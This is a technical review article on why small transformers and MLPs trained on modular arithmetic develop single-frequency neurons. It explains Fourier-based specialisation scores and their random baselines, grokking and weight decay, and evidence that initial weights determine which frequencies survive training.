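# Frequency-specialised neurons in small transformers: their origin in training or initialisation, and their relation to overfitting

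## Modular addition, Fourier frequencies and the three questions

Small neural networks that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, tend to develop single-frequency neurons. As the input number runs through its range, such a neuron's response rises and falls as one wave with a fixed number of cycles, and other frequencies are almost absent. Every weight in the network starts as a random number. One question is whether these random numbers already favour one wave in each neuron, which training only amplifies, or whether training would produce single waves from almost any starting point. Another is whether the specialisation indicates that the network has memorised its training examples or that it has learned the rule.

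### The task and the networks

The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 113, adding 100 and 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The possible inputs and answers are the residues 0, 1, …, p−1. Researchers usually choose an odd prime for p, which simplifies the Fourier analysis below.

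For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, each with one right answer, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the exercise to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. The network receives the residues as unrelated symbols, so renaming all the numbers at random would make the task no harder. Nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56, and only the answers contain information about the order of the numbers.

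Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained the network that much of the later work refers back to. It is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, but with a single layer. Its input consists of three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and it computes an answer in four steps:

1. The embedding replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers and adds a second list that marks the symbol's position.
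2. Attention mixes the lists for a and b into the list at the equals sign. Four attention heads do this in parallel, in proportions that depend on a and b themselves.
3. Each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the resulting list. If the sum is positive the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero, a cut-off rule that goes by the name ReLU. Together these neurons form the MLP (multilayer perceptron).
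4. The output matrices turn the 512 neuron values into 113 scores, the logits, one for each candidate answer c. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

The weights are the adjustable numbers in these steps. Their starting values come from a random number generator, which is called random initialisation, and the seed is the number that sets the generator. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs (3,830) for 40,000 epochs. In each epoch, the training procedure goes through all the training pairs once, then shifts every weight a little in a direction that should lower the loss. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over pairs. It is ln 113, about 4.73, when the network spreads the probability evenly over the 113 answers, and close to zero when it puts nearly all the probability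 on the right answer.

Many of the most exact results concern a simpler network with two layers and no attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each neuron has p input weights, one per residue, and p output weights, one per candidate answer. For the pair (a, b), the neuron adds its input weights for a and b, applies a simple function such as ReLU or squaring, and multiplies its output weights by the result. A proof about this network does not automatically apply to a transformer, which has attention between the embedding and the neurons.

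### Rewriting a list of weights as waves

A neuron's p input weights are a list of p numbers, and the discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list as a constant plus a sum of waves. For odd p the frequencies are k = 1, 2, …, (p−1)/2. The wave of frequency k is cos(2πkj/p), shifted sideways by some amount, and it goes through k full cycles as j runs over the residues. Larger k adds nothing new, because at whole-number j the cosine of frequency p−k coincides with the cosine of frequency k. To find how much of frequency k a list w contains, multiply the list entry by entry with the cosine and with the sine, and add up:

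C_k = (2/p) · Σ_j w_j cos(2πkj/p)

S_k = (2/p) · Σ_j w_j sin(2πkj/p)

The magnitude at frequency k is √(C_k² + S_k²). C_k and S_k also determine the phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along the residues.

When p = 5, the only frequencies are 1 and 2. The list (3, −0.19, −1.31, −1.31, −0.19) is twice the cosine of frequency 1 plus the cosine of frequency 2. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), so C_1 = (2/5)(3 − 0.06 + 1.06 + 1.06 − 0.06) = 2. The same sum at frequency 2 gives 1, and both sine sums are zero. Energy is proportional to the square of the magnitude, so frequency 1 holds 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of it. This percentage is called the top-frequency share and is one of several scores for how specialised a neuron is.

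For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and a random list of weights contains all of them in unequal amounts. He et al. described each neuron of their untrained two-layer network this way, as a sum over every frequency k, each with its own magnitude and phase. They then trained a ReLU version with 512 neurons at p = 23 on the whole addition table, with no test set. Each neuron's weights started as a mixture of 11 frequencies, and after training they followed a single cosine almost perfectly.

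### Why a wave helps with addition

With w = 2πk/p, each residue a corresponds to the angle wa on a circle. Adding residues then amounts to adding angles, and sums wrap around at p because p steps of size w make a whole number of turns. The network needs a score for each candidate c that peaks at the right one. The function cos(w(a + b − c)) is such a score because it reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo p.

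Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer builds this score in stages. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Attention and the MLP multiply them together, which gives the sum of the angles through the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output matrices then combine these values with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get cos(w(a+b−c)). Only multiplying waves in a by waves in b requires more than weighted sums.

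One frequency is not quite enough in practice. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the right answer 37 scores 1, but 29 and 45 both score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. Frequency 35 also gives 37 a score of 1, but gives 29 and 45 a score of −0.990, so adding the two waves rules them out. Other wrong answers still score high at both frequencies. A third and a fourth wave help with these because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

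A single neuron's contribution is easiest to see in the two-layer network. Suppose the neuron's input weights follow cos(wj + φ), where φ is the input phase, and its activation function is squaring. On the pair (a, b) it computes (cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))², and the expansion includes a term in cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). If the output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ), with the same frequency and twice the phase, the product contains cos(w(a+b−c)), which does not depend on φ and peaks at the right answer. The neuron's phase misalignment is the size of the difference between its output phase and twice its input phase. When the misalignment is not zero, the peak of this term moves away from the right answer.

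The product also contains unwanted terms that depend on φ. These cancel when several neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, prove that five such neurons are enough for an exact solution with a squaring activation. They also trained a five-neuron ReLU network at p = 67, with its embedding fixed to a circle in advance. It reached perfect accuracy, and its output weights went round the circle twice as fast as its input weights.

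### What the 2023 study found

In the trained p = 113 transformer, the embedding had a non-negligible size at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. They approximated each MLP neuron's output, as a function of a and b, by a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. This expression explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). These neurons form groups by frequency, with 44 at frequency 14, and the weights from each group to the logits contain almost only that group's frequency. The remaining 79 neurons fit less well, so a single frequency does not adequately describe every neuron in this network.

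To check whether the periodic weights contribute to the answer, the team ran ablations, deleting parts of the computation and measuring the change in loss. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits raised it significantly. Deleting all five from the neurons' input to the output matrices raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing. When they kept the key frequencies in the logits and deleted everything else, by their count 95% of the frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This gain is tiny in absolute terms because the network was already answering almost perfectly, but it means the deleted components were slightly harmful noise. Four more runs from other seeds used the same algorithm with different key frequencies.

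McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that MLPs and transformers all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors). In their view, earlier researchers mistook differences between neurons for differences between algorithms.

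Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, re-examined the released weights of the p = 113 transformer and confirmed that it gets all 12,769 pairs right. They then varied the inputs continuously instead of using only the discrete residues. At all five key frequencies, the internal computation departs from the ideal multiplication of rotations, with median distortions between 0.30 and 0.45 on a scale where the ideal is 0, so knowing the algorithm is evidently not enough to determine how the weights implement it.

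### Memorising, overfitting, grokking and weight decay

A network can get its training pairs right without using waves. The p = 113 transformer has over 200,000 weights for 3,830 training pairs, which is enough to store something like a lookup table. A memorising solution is a set of weights that fits the training examples but doesn't give right answers on unseen ones. The result is overfitting, which means low error on training data and high error on unseen data.

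Power and colleagues found that a network that overfits such tables can later generalise. In their best-known run, they trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to come close to perfect. They named this effect grokking, which now means good test performance that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. The one-layer transformer at p = 113 had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 and generalised at around epoch 10,000.

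Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, say a network has fitted its training data once the correct answer has the highest logit for every training pair. The loss can still be well above zero then, because it also depends on confidence. In their two-layer networks, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. In their one-block transformer at p = 113, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that the neurons have stopped changing.

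Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues the factor is 0.999, so a weight that the training data do nothing to sustain halves roughly every 700 steps. This steadily discourages solutions that need large weights. In their one-layer transformers, grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a general name for pressures towards simpler solutions). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also identifies weight decay as the dominant control over whether and when grokking occurs, across several architectures. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the table, the networks generalised immediately instead of after a delay.

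Still, grokking does not require weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division run. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a much simpler classifier, with one informative input and many irrelevant ones. They prove that it can grok without weight decay and that too much weight decay can stop it from ever reaching a given test accuracy.

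### Three questions

"Do single-frequency neurons come from training or from initialisation?" sounds like one question, but it covers two, and the dispute about memorising adds another:

- Why does a neuron end up with a single frequency at all, when it could have kept a mixture?
- Which frequency does it end up with?
- How does specialisation relate to overfitting?

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with just one neuron on this task need not produce a single frequency. So the question of why a neuron has a single frequency at all comes before the question of why it has a particular value of k.

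In a two-layer network, He and colleagues trace each neuron's final frequency to the magnitudes and phases of its waves in the random starting weights. Even if this is right, it doesn't mean the neuron was specialised before training, because a mixture of waves in which one has a slight head start is still a mixture. Training could then be the reason the neuron has only one frequency, even though initialisation determined which one.

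Overfitting is a separate question from the other two. Waves don't prove that a network has learned the rule, even though they belong to the solution that generalises in the p = 113 transformer. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay that began to generalise, then switched to a memorising solution that had periodic embeddings.

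## How specialisation is measured, and what an untrained network scores

Any claim that neurons were specialised before training requires a score for specialisation and a baseline from random weights. Researchers use several scores, all of which use the Fourier transform to measure how unevenly the energy is distributed over the frequencies. These scores have different values for a perfect single-frequency neuron, and most are above their minimum for random weights.

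### Scores for one list of weights

Let K = (p−1)/2 be the number of frequencies, and let q_k be the fraction of a list's energy at frequency k, ignoring the constant term:

q_k = (C_k² + S_k²) / Σ_i (C_i² + S_i²)

The top-frequency share is the largest of these fractions:

share = max_k q_k

The share of energy at the strongest frequency is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the rest of the energy is distributed. A list with 60% of its energy at one frequency and 40% at another gets the same share as a list with 60% at one frequency and the rest spread over fifty others.

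The inverse participation ratio (IPR) takes the whole list into account. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, borrowed it from the physics of localisation. For coefficients x_1, …, x_n it is

IPR = Σ x_i⁴ / (Σ x_i²)²

This measure equals 1 when only one coefficient is non-zero, and 1/n when all n are equally large. Its reciprocal gives the effective number of coefficients, which is 4 when four are equal and the rest are zero.

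Spectral entropy treats the fractions q_k as probabilities:

H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

A single wave has entropy zero, and a list with equal energy at every frequency has the maximum, ln K. Dividing the entropy by ln K gives a scale from 0 to 1, where low values indicate specialisation.

The Gini coefficient is better known as a measure of income inequality. For magnitudes m_1 ≤ … ≤ m_K, sorted from smallest to largest, it is

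G = Σ_i (2i − K − 1) m_i / (K · Σ_i m_i)

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this form. The score is 0 when all the magnitudes are equal and 1 − 1/K when only one is non-zero, which is close to 1 when the number of frequencies, K, is large.

The p = 5 list from the previous section, with magnitudes 2 and 1, has an IPR of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and an entropy of 0.50, or 0.72 when divided by ln 2. The Gini coefficient is only 0.17, because with two frequencies it can't exceed 0.5.

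### A pure wave, random numbers and a single residue

The table gives the scores of a pure cosine, a list of random Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers, and a list that is 1 at one residue and 0 elsewhere. All its values were calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from published results. For the random lists they are expected values, and the Gini values are approximate.

| Score | Pure cosine, p = 113 | Random, p = 113 | Random, p = 23 | One residue, p = 113 |
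|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-frequency share | 1 | 0.082 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| IPR, one entry per frequency | 1 | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.018 |
| IPR, sines and cosines separate | 0.5 to 1 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient of magnitudes | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Entropy divided by ln K | 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1 |

The pure cosine has two IPR rows because the result depends on what counts as a coefficient. A wave cos(wj + φ) has a cosine coefficient of cos φ and a sine coefficient of −sin φ. If these enter the list as separate items, then

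IPR = cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ = 1 − ½ sin²(2φ)

If sine and cosine coefficients are counted separately, the IPR of a single wave is 1 at phase zero, 0.5 at 45 degrees, and 0.75 on average over evenly spread phases. He et al. count them this way, and the phases in their trained two-layer network are close to evenly spread, so its neurons would average an IPR of about 0.75 even if each were a perfect single wave. The usual complex Fourier transform instead represents one real wave by two equally large coefficients, at k and p−k, which gives an IPR of 0.5 at every phase. Since 0.5, 0.75 and 1 can all describe the same perfectly specialised neurons, comparing IPR values between papers is risky without knowing how each paper counts coefficients.

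*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks a "spectral entropy" and a separate Fourier alignment score at p = 97. Phase also distorts this alignment score. The score correlates each main direction of the network's internal representation with every sine and every cosine and keeps the best match, but a perfect wave halfway between a sine and a cosine correlates only 0.71 with either.

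For the random list, suppose all p weights come from the same Gaussian distribution. The sums C_k and S_k are then independent Gaussians of equal spread, so no frequency has an advantage on average. The energy fractions behave like the pieces of a stick broken at K−1 random points. The expected length of the longest piece is

H_K / K, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

The expected top share is 8.2% for p = 113 (H_56 = 4.61), 27% for p = 23 (H_11 = 3.02), and 0.18% for p = 9,973, the modulus that LeDoux (2026) uses in *The Order Is The Message*. The formula is also nearly right for other independent random weights, because each Fourier sum includes many of them.

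A score has to exceed these values to be evidence of specialisation "at the start". Every random list has a strongest frequency, so finding one in an untrained neuron is no evidence of specialisation. A share of 27% would be ordinary at p = 23, but at p = 113 fewer than two random lists in a million reach it.

Some random lists score well above the average by chance, especially at small p. About 1% of random lists at p = 23 have more than half their energy at one frequency, so a layer of 512 neurons would contain around five such lists of input weights. At p = 113, the highest top share among 512 random lists is typically about 18%. Even at p = 23, the chance that a random list's top share exceeds 85% is below one in ten million, so random weight lists are not single-frequency in any useful sense.

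In an untrained neuron, one frequency can still start out stronger than the rest. The second-strongest frequency has an expected share of (H_K − 1)/K. At p = 113 this is 6.4%, against 8.2% for the strongest, and at p = 23 it is 18%, against 27%. A neuron in a two-layer network also has output weights, with their own strongest frequency. If the input and output weights are independent, their strongest frequencies coincide with probability 1/K, or 1.8% at p = 113, so before training they usually differ.

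The list that singles out one residue scores lowest of the three. If the 1 is at residue r, then C_k = (2/p)cos(2πkr/p) and S_k = (2/p)sin(2πkr/p), so the magnitude is 2/p at every frequency. Its top share is 2/(p−1), or 1.8% at p = 113, well below the random baseline. A neuron with these weights would be a natural part of a lookup table. It would be highly specialised in the everyday sense, because it responds to only one of the 113 numbers, but it scores low because the Fourier scores only detect specialisation to particular frequencies.

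### Single neurons, whole matrices, weights and activations

The same formulas apply to a whole weight matrix. Nanda and colleagues applied them to their transformer's embedding matrix, which has 113 rows, one for each residue, and 128 columns. They took the Fourier transform of every column, combined the 128 results at each frequency into one norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and computed the Gini coefficient of the resulting spectrum. They did the same for the matrix that maps neurons to logits.

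A spectrum for the whole matrix is poor evidence about single neurons. In the trained two-layer network of He and colleagues, each neuron has a single frequency, but together the neurons cover all 11 frequencies at p = 23. If each frequency had an equal share of equally strong neurons, every neuron would have a top share of 1, but the matrix would have a flat spectrum and a Gini coefficient of 0. Conversely, a matrix with only five strong frequencies could consist of neurons that each mix all five.

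The random baseline is also lower, because combining 128 random columns averages out most of the differences between frequencies. A direct calculation gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.025 for a random 113-by-128 matrix, compared with 0.29 for a single random list.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, introduced two more scores for whole matrices, using one-layer transformers at p = 97. Let μ_k and ν_k be the cosine and sine coefficients of the matrix at frequency k, each with one entry per column, and let ‖ ‖ stand for the norm. The first score, Fourier Frequency Density, previously went by the name Fourier Frequency Sparsity:

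FFD = (1/2K) · Σ_k [ 1(‖μ_k‖ > ½ max_i ‖μ_i‖) + 1(‖ν_k‖ > ½ max_i ‖ν_i‖) ]

Here 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the fraction of coefficients that exceed half of the largest one of their kind, so a low value means that a few frequencies dominate. The second score is the Fourier Coefficient Ratio:

FCR = (1/K) · Σ_k min(‖μ_k‖/‖ν_k‖, ‖ν_k‖/‖μ_k‖)

A low ratio means that at most frequencies either the cosine or the sine is much larger than the other. It can be low even if all frequencies are equally strong, so it doesn't measure concentration on a few of them. The paper's sums for μ_k and ν_k cover only half of the residues, while a full Fourier transform covers all of them. With the full transform, a random 97-by-128 embedding would have a density of 1.0 and a ratio of about 0.93, by direct calculation.

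Researchers also choose whether to measure weights or activations. Doshi and colleagues scored weights in a two-layer network at p = 97, where each neuron has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the answers. They averaged the three lists' IPRs to score each neuron. A neuron in a transformer has no such lists, because its input weights multiply a 128-number mixture produced by attention. Nanda and colleagues therefore applied their 85% test to activations, meaning the neuron's output for every pair (a, b).

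Activations score slightly lower than weights even in an ideal case. If a ReLU neuron's input weights follow the same pure cosine for a and b, the cut-off at zero adds waves at multiples of the original frequency. About 96% of the variance remains in the original waves in a and b and their products, so the neuron still passes an 85% threshold.

Other scores have a much lower ceiling. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a "Fourier fraction", the share of a whole layer's activation energy that depends only on a + b. With a squaring activation, a neuron with pure cosine weights produces waves in a + b and a − b of amplitude 1, and waves in 2a and 2b of amplitude ½. Squaring the amplitudes gives a fraction of 1/(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/5. A similar calculation for a ReLU neuron with the same weights gives about 0.11. In their two-layer ReLU networks at p = 31, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12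 as the networks generalised. The final score is about what perfectly single-frequency neurons would produce, so its low value doesn't imply weak structure. It also doesn't establish that the neurons are single-frequency, since any function of a + b counts.

Untrained networks can also score well above pure noise on activations. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, averaged each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same answer and found its strongest frequency. The score is the fraction of neurons that share the most common strongest frequency, corrected for chance. Its 95th percentile was 0.195 in untrained two-layer transformers set up for multiplication modulo 113, compared with 0.022 for Gaussian noise. Sivasankar suggests that the averaging itself may create some of this structure, but did not test this. The score measures agreement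 between neurons, so it is weak evidence of how concentrated any one neuron is on a single frequency. Even so, the gap is a good reason to take the baseline for activations from untrained networks, because the 8.2% above applies to random lists of weights and may not hold for a transformer's activations.

This score also depends on counting conventions. In a synthetic layer where every neuron had the same frequency, Sivasankar got 0.52 instead of 1.00 when the two complex coefficients of that wave were counted separately, because rounding errors determined which of the two each neuron was assigned to.

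*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports a quantity with a similar name but a different meaning, the participation ratio (Σ a_j)² / (n Σ a_j²), where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons. It measures how many neurons are in use, not how many frequencies each neuron contains. A high value means that the computation is spread over the layer.

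| Source | Score | Applies to | Computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | IPR | Each neuron | Weights |
| He and colleagues | IPR | Each neuron, then averaged | Weights |
| Nanda and colleagues | Variance explained by one frequency | Each neuron | Activations |
| Nanda and colleagues | Gini coefficient | Whole matrix | Weights |
| Nguyen | Top-frequency share | Each neuron | Activations |
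| Nguyen | Gini coefficient | Whole matrix | Weights |
| Furuta and colleagues | Density and coefficient ratio | Whole matrix | Weights |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | Fourier fraction | Whole layer | Activations |
| Sivasankar | Agreement on one frequency | Whole layer | Activations |

### The same neurons in the wrong basis

A Fourier transform needs the residues in some order. The natural order 0, 1, 2, … suits addition, because adding 1 moves every residue one place along. Multiplication doesn't shift the residues evenly in this order, which for a while made networks trained on it look less structured than they are.

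Furuta and colleagues trained their transformers on several operations and applied their two scores, density and ratio, to the embedding. With addition, the density fell as the network generalised, while the ratio stayed high. With multiplication, the density stayed at 1.0 throughout and the ratio fell. They concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies equally, with a bias towards cosines. This suggests that the network lacks the few clean frequencies seen with addition.

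Nguyen found the few frequencies by reordering the residues. Every prime p has a primitive root, a number g whose powers modulo p run through all the non-zero residues. For p = 7, g can be 3, whose powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. The discrete logarithm of a residue is the exponent that produces it, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. The product of 2 and 6 is 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Adding their logarithms gives the same result, because the sum is 5 and the fifth power of 3 is also 5 modulo 7. Multiplying non-zero residues modulo p is therefore equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo p−1.

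A wave that is smooth in the order of the powers looks erratic in the natural order. One full cosine cycle over 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In the natural order, from 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, with the architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. It trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs of non-zero residues and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the same trained network twice, once with the residues in natural order (the additive basis) and once in order of their discrete logarithms (the multiplicative basis):

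| Score | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with over 85% of energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Mean top-frequency share of neuron activations | 0.054 | 0.925 |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |

The paper labels the last row "inverse participation ratio", but that ratio can't exceed 1, so these values are evidently its reciprocal. Frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stand out in the multiplicative basis. The result also held at ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of random seeds at p = 113.

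In the multiplicative basis, 97% of the neurons pass the test, although their additive figures look like those of a network with no specialised neurons. Nguyen's additive waves had a period of 112, to match the 112 non-zero residues, but a period of 113 would not have revealed the specialisation either. Gauss sums, from number theory, give the exact spectrum in that case. A weight list that is a perfect multiplicative wave spreads over all 56 additive frequencies, and its top share is at most 2/K, or 3.6%, less than half the top share for random numbers.

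The bias towards cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw may have the same cause. The residue −1 lies halfway round the cycle of powers, so a wave with an even multiplicative frequency has equal values at a and −a, and therefore contains only cosines in the additive basis. Three of Nguyen's four frequencies are even.

To isolate the effect of the order, Sivasankar used 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication at three primes, and read the same averaged activations in discrete-logarithm order, natural order and random orders. In all 60, agreement between neurons reached a fixed threshold first in discrete-logarithm order. Part of that lead comes from a higher starting level, as untrained networks at p = 113 had a 95th percentile of 0.195 in discrete-logarithm order and 0.049 in natural order. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise from each order's untrained level, discrete-logarithm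 order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime.

A low score can mean that a neuron mixes many waves, or that it is tuned to one wave in a basis nobody has tried. Trying orders until one gives a high score doesn't show which is true, because 112 residues can be ordered in enough ways to make almost any list look like a wave. The discrete-logarithm order avoids this problem because it comes from the task. It depends on which of the 48 primitive roots of 113 is chosen, but a different choice only renames the frequencies and leaves every top share unchanged.

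For addition modulo a prime, the natural order of the residues already fits the task. Relabelling every residue j as 3j, for example, would preserve addition and only rename the frequencies. If a neuron in an addition network has a low top-frequency share, the order of the residues is therefore unlikely to be the reason. More probably, its activation combines several waves, or it responds to particular residues.

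## The case that the initial weights decide

Any random list of weights contains every frequency, so an untrained network already has them all and training doesn't have to create any. Training could instead strengthen the frequencies that start with an advantage and let the others fade. If so, anyone who knew the selection rule could predict from the initial weights which frequencies would survive.

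For single neurons in two-layer networks, He and colleagues have proved a rule of this kind, in which the winning frequency depends on each frequency's initial magnitude and phase misalignment. The evidence for whole networks is experimental.

### Different seeds, different frequencies

The one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained from five seeds ended with these key frequencies:

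| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each. If every run drew its frequencies at random from the 56 available, the expected number of such matches would be about 2.8, so the table gives no sign that the task favours particular frequencies. The choice must depend on something random in each run. The initial weights are the obvious candidate, but a seed can also determine which 30% of the pairs the network trains on.

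*Context Staircase* (2026) compares ten networks that differ only in their seed. They share the same dataset, architecture and training settings, and all start from small initial weights. The frequency that best matches the final embedding still varies, so the choice of training pairs can't explain the variation. The initial weights are the main remaining candidate, though perhaps not the only one. A seed can also set the order of the training examples, and LeDoux found that a fixed order can itself determine the strongest frequency.

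Newer work on transformers also links the key frequencies to the random seed. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes the key frequencies of a one-layer transformer as random and seed-dependent, and the run it analyses has only two, 1 and 12. When Fuentes and colleagues trained six new networks with the p = 113 design, they identified the five strongest embedding frequencies separately for each network. But variation between seeds is weaker evidence than a rule that predicts which frequencies a network will learn.

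In some architectures, the set of frequencies used by the whole network has little room to vary. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that about four frequencies hold 90% of the Fourier power in a transformer's embedding. An MLP that takes the residues as input without an embedding spreads its first-layer weights over most of the 48 frequencies. Each neuron in such an MLP may still settle on one frequency, and the seed may affect which one, but the network's overall set hardly changes if it includes nearly every frequency.

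*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares architectures at a single seed. Two MLPs with different activation functions share two of their strongest frequencies, 6 and 21, while a transformer uses neither. The paper suggests that the MLPs have found a common solution. A shared initial embedding could also explain the match, because the same seed can produce the same embedding in two networks of the same shape.

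### Which frequencies survive in an embedding

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested whether the initial random weights predict which frequencies survive training. Their network has no attention. It gives each residue an embedding of 128 trainable numbers, joins the embeddings of a and b, and passes the resulting 256 numbers through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The modulus is 59, so there are 29 frequencies. They trained on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, with weight decay strong enough to make the network generalise quickly.

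A frequency's signal in the embedding is the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients over the 128 columns. All 29 signals are similar at first. By direct calculation, the strongest typically starts about 19% above the average and the weakest about 17% below. After training, only three to five frequencies have a large signal and the rest have almost none. Each surviving frequency arranges the residues on a circle, so the paper also calls the frequencies circles and compares them to species competing for limited resources. More frequencies survive when the embedding has more dimensions.

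To test whether the small initial differences matter, the team generated 10 random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP's initial weights and the data split. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the fraction of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

A correlation could have some other cause, so they also changed the initial weights directly. They took a random embedding, enlarged or shrank one frequency, and then trained as usual. A frequency that started far larger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one that started far smaller rarely did. This is the best evidence that initial weights can decide the outcome, because they changed only one frequency in the embedding. However, to survive that reliably, a frequency needed a much larger advantage than frequencies normally have in a random embedding.

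In another experiment, they built embeddings with two strong frequencies and gave all the others a signal near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often as its signal increased.

They also looked at how quickly each signal changed in the first few training steps, which they call the initial gradient. Frequencies whose signals started large and shrank slowly were the most likely to survive. A linear classifier using the initial signal and the gradient at step 4 separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy.

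The team also tested the effect of removing frequencies before training. They trained a network normally and noted its two strongest frequencies at the end. They then went back to the initial embedding, deleted all other frequencies, and trained again. The network reached a test loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just these two, and got there faster than the original. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, the network had difficulty training and ended up with at least three. Some frequencies evidently suit a given network better than others. But the team chose the good pair from a finished run, so the experiment doesn't show that the pair could have been identified from the initial signals alone.

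### Revived frequencies and early gradients

The correlation of 0.85 is for averages over many runs, and single runs are harder to predict. Ding and colleagues say that a large initial signal makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The variation between runs with the same embedding must come from the MLP's initial weights or from the training data. If it comes from the MLP, the initial weights still decide the outcome, though not the ones in the embedding. The experiment changed the MLP's initial weights and the data together, so it can't separate their effects.

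Only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that every frequency dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's 83.8% accuracy is no better than that, unless its data contained a larger share of survivors. The correlation and the enlarged-frequency experiment don't have this problem, so they are much better support.

The gradient at the first step also depends on the training pairs and the loss function, not only on the initial weights, and by step 4 the network has already trained a little. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) analyses a two-layer network in which the first gradient to reach the hidden weights is pure random noise, because it has passed through random output weights. The hidden layer stays mostly unchanged while the output layer learns. If Ding's network behaves similarly, its earliest gradients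 reflect the random weights of the MLP more than any progress on the task. This would support the case that the initial weights decide, but it would make the relevant rule hard to read from the embedding.

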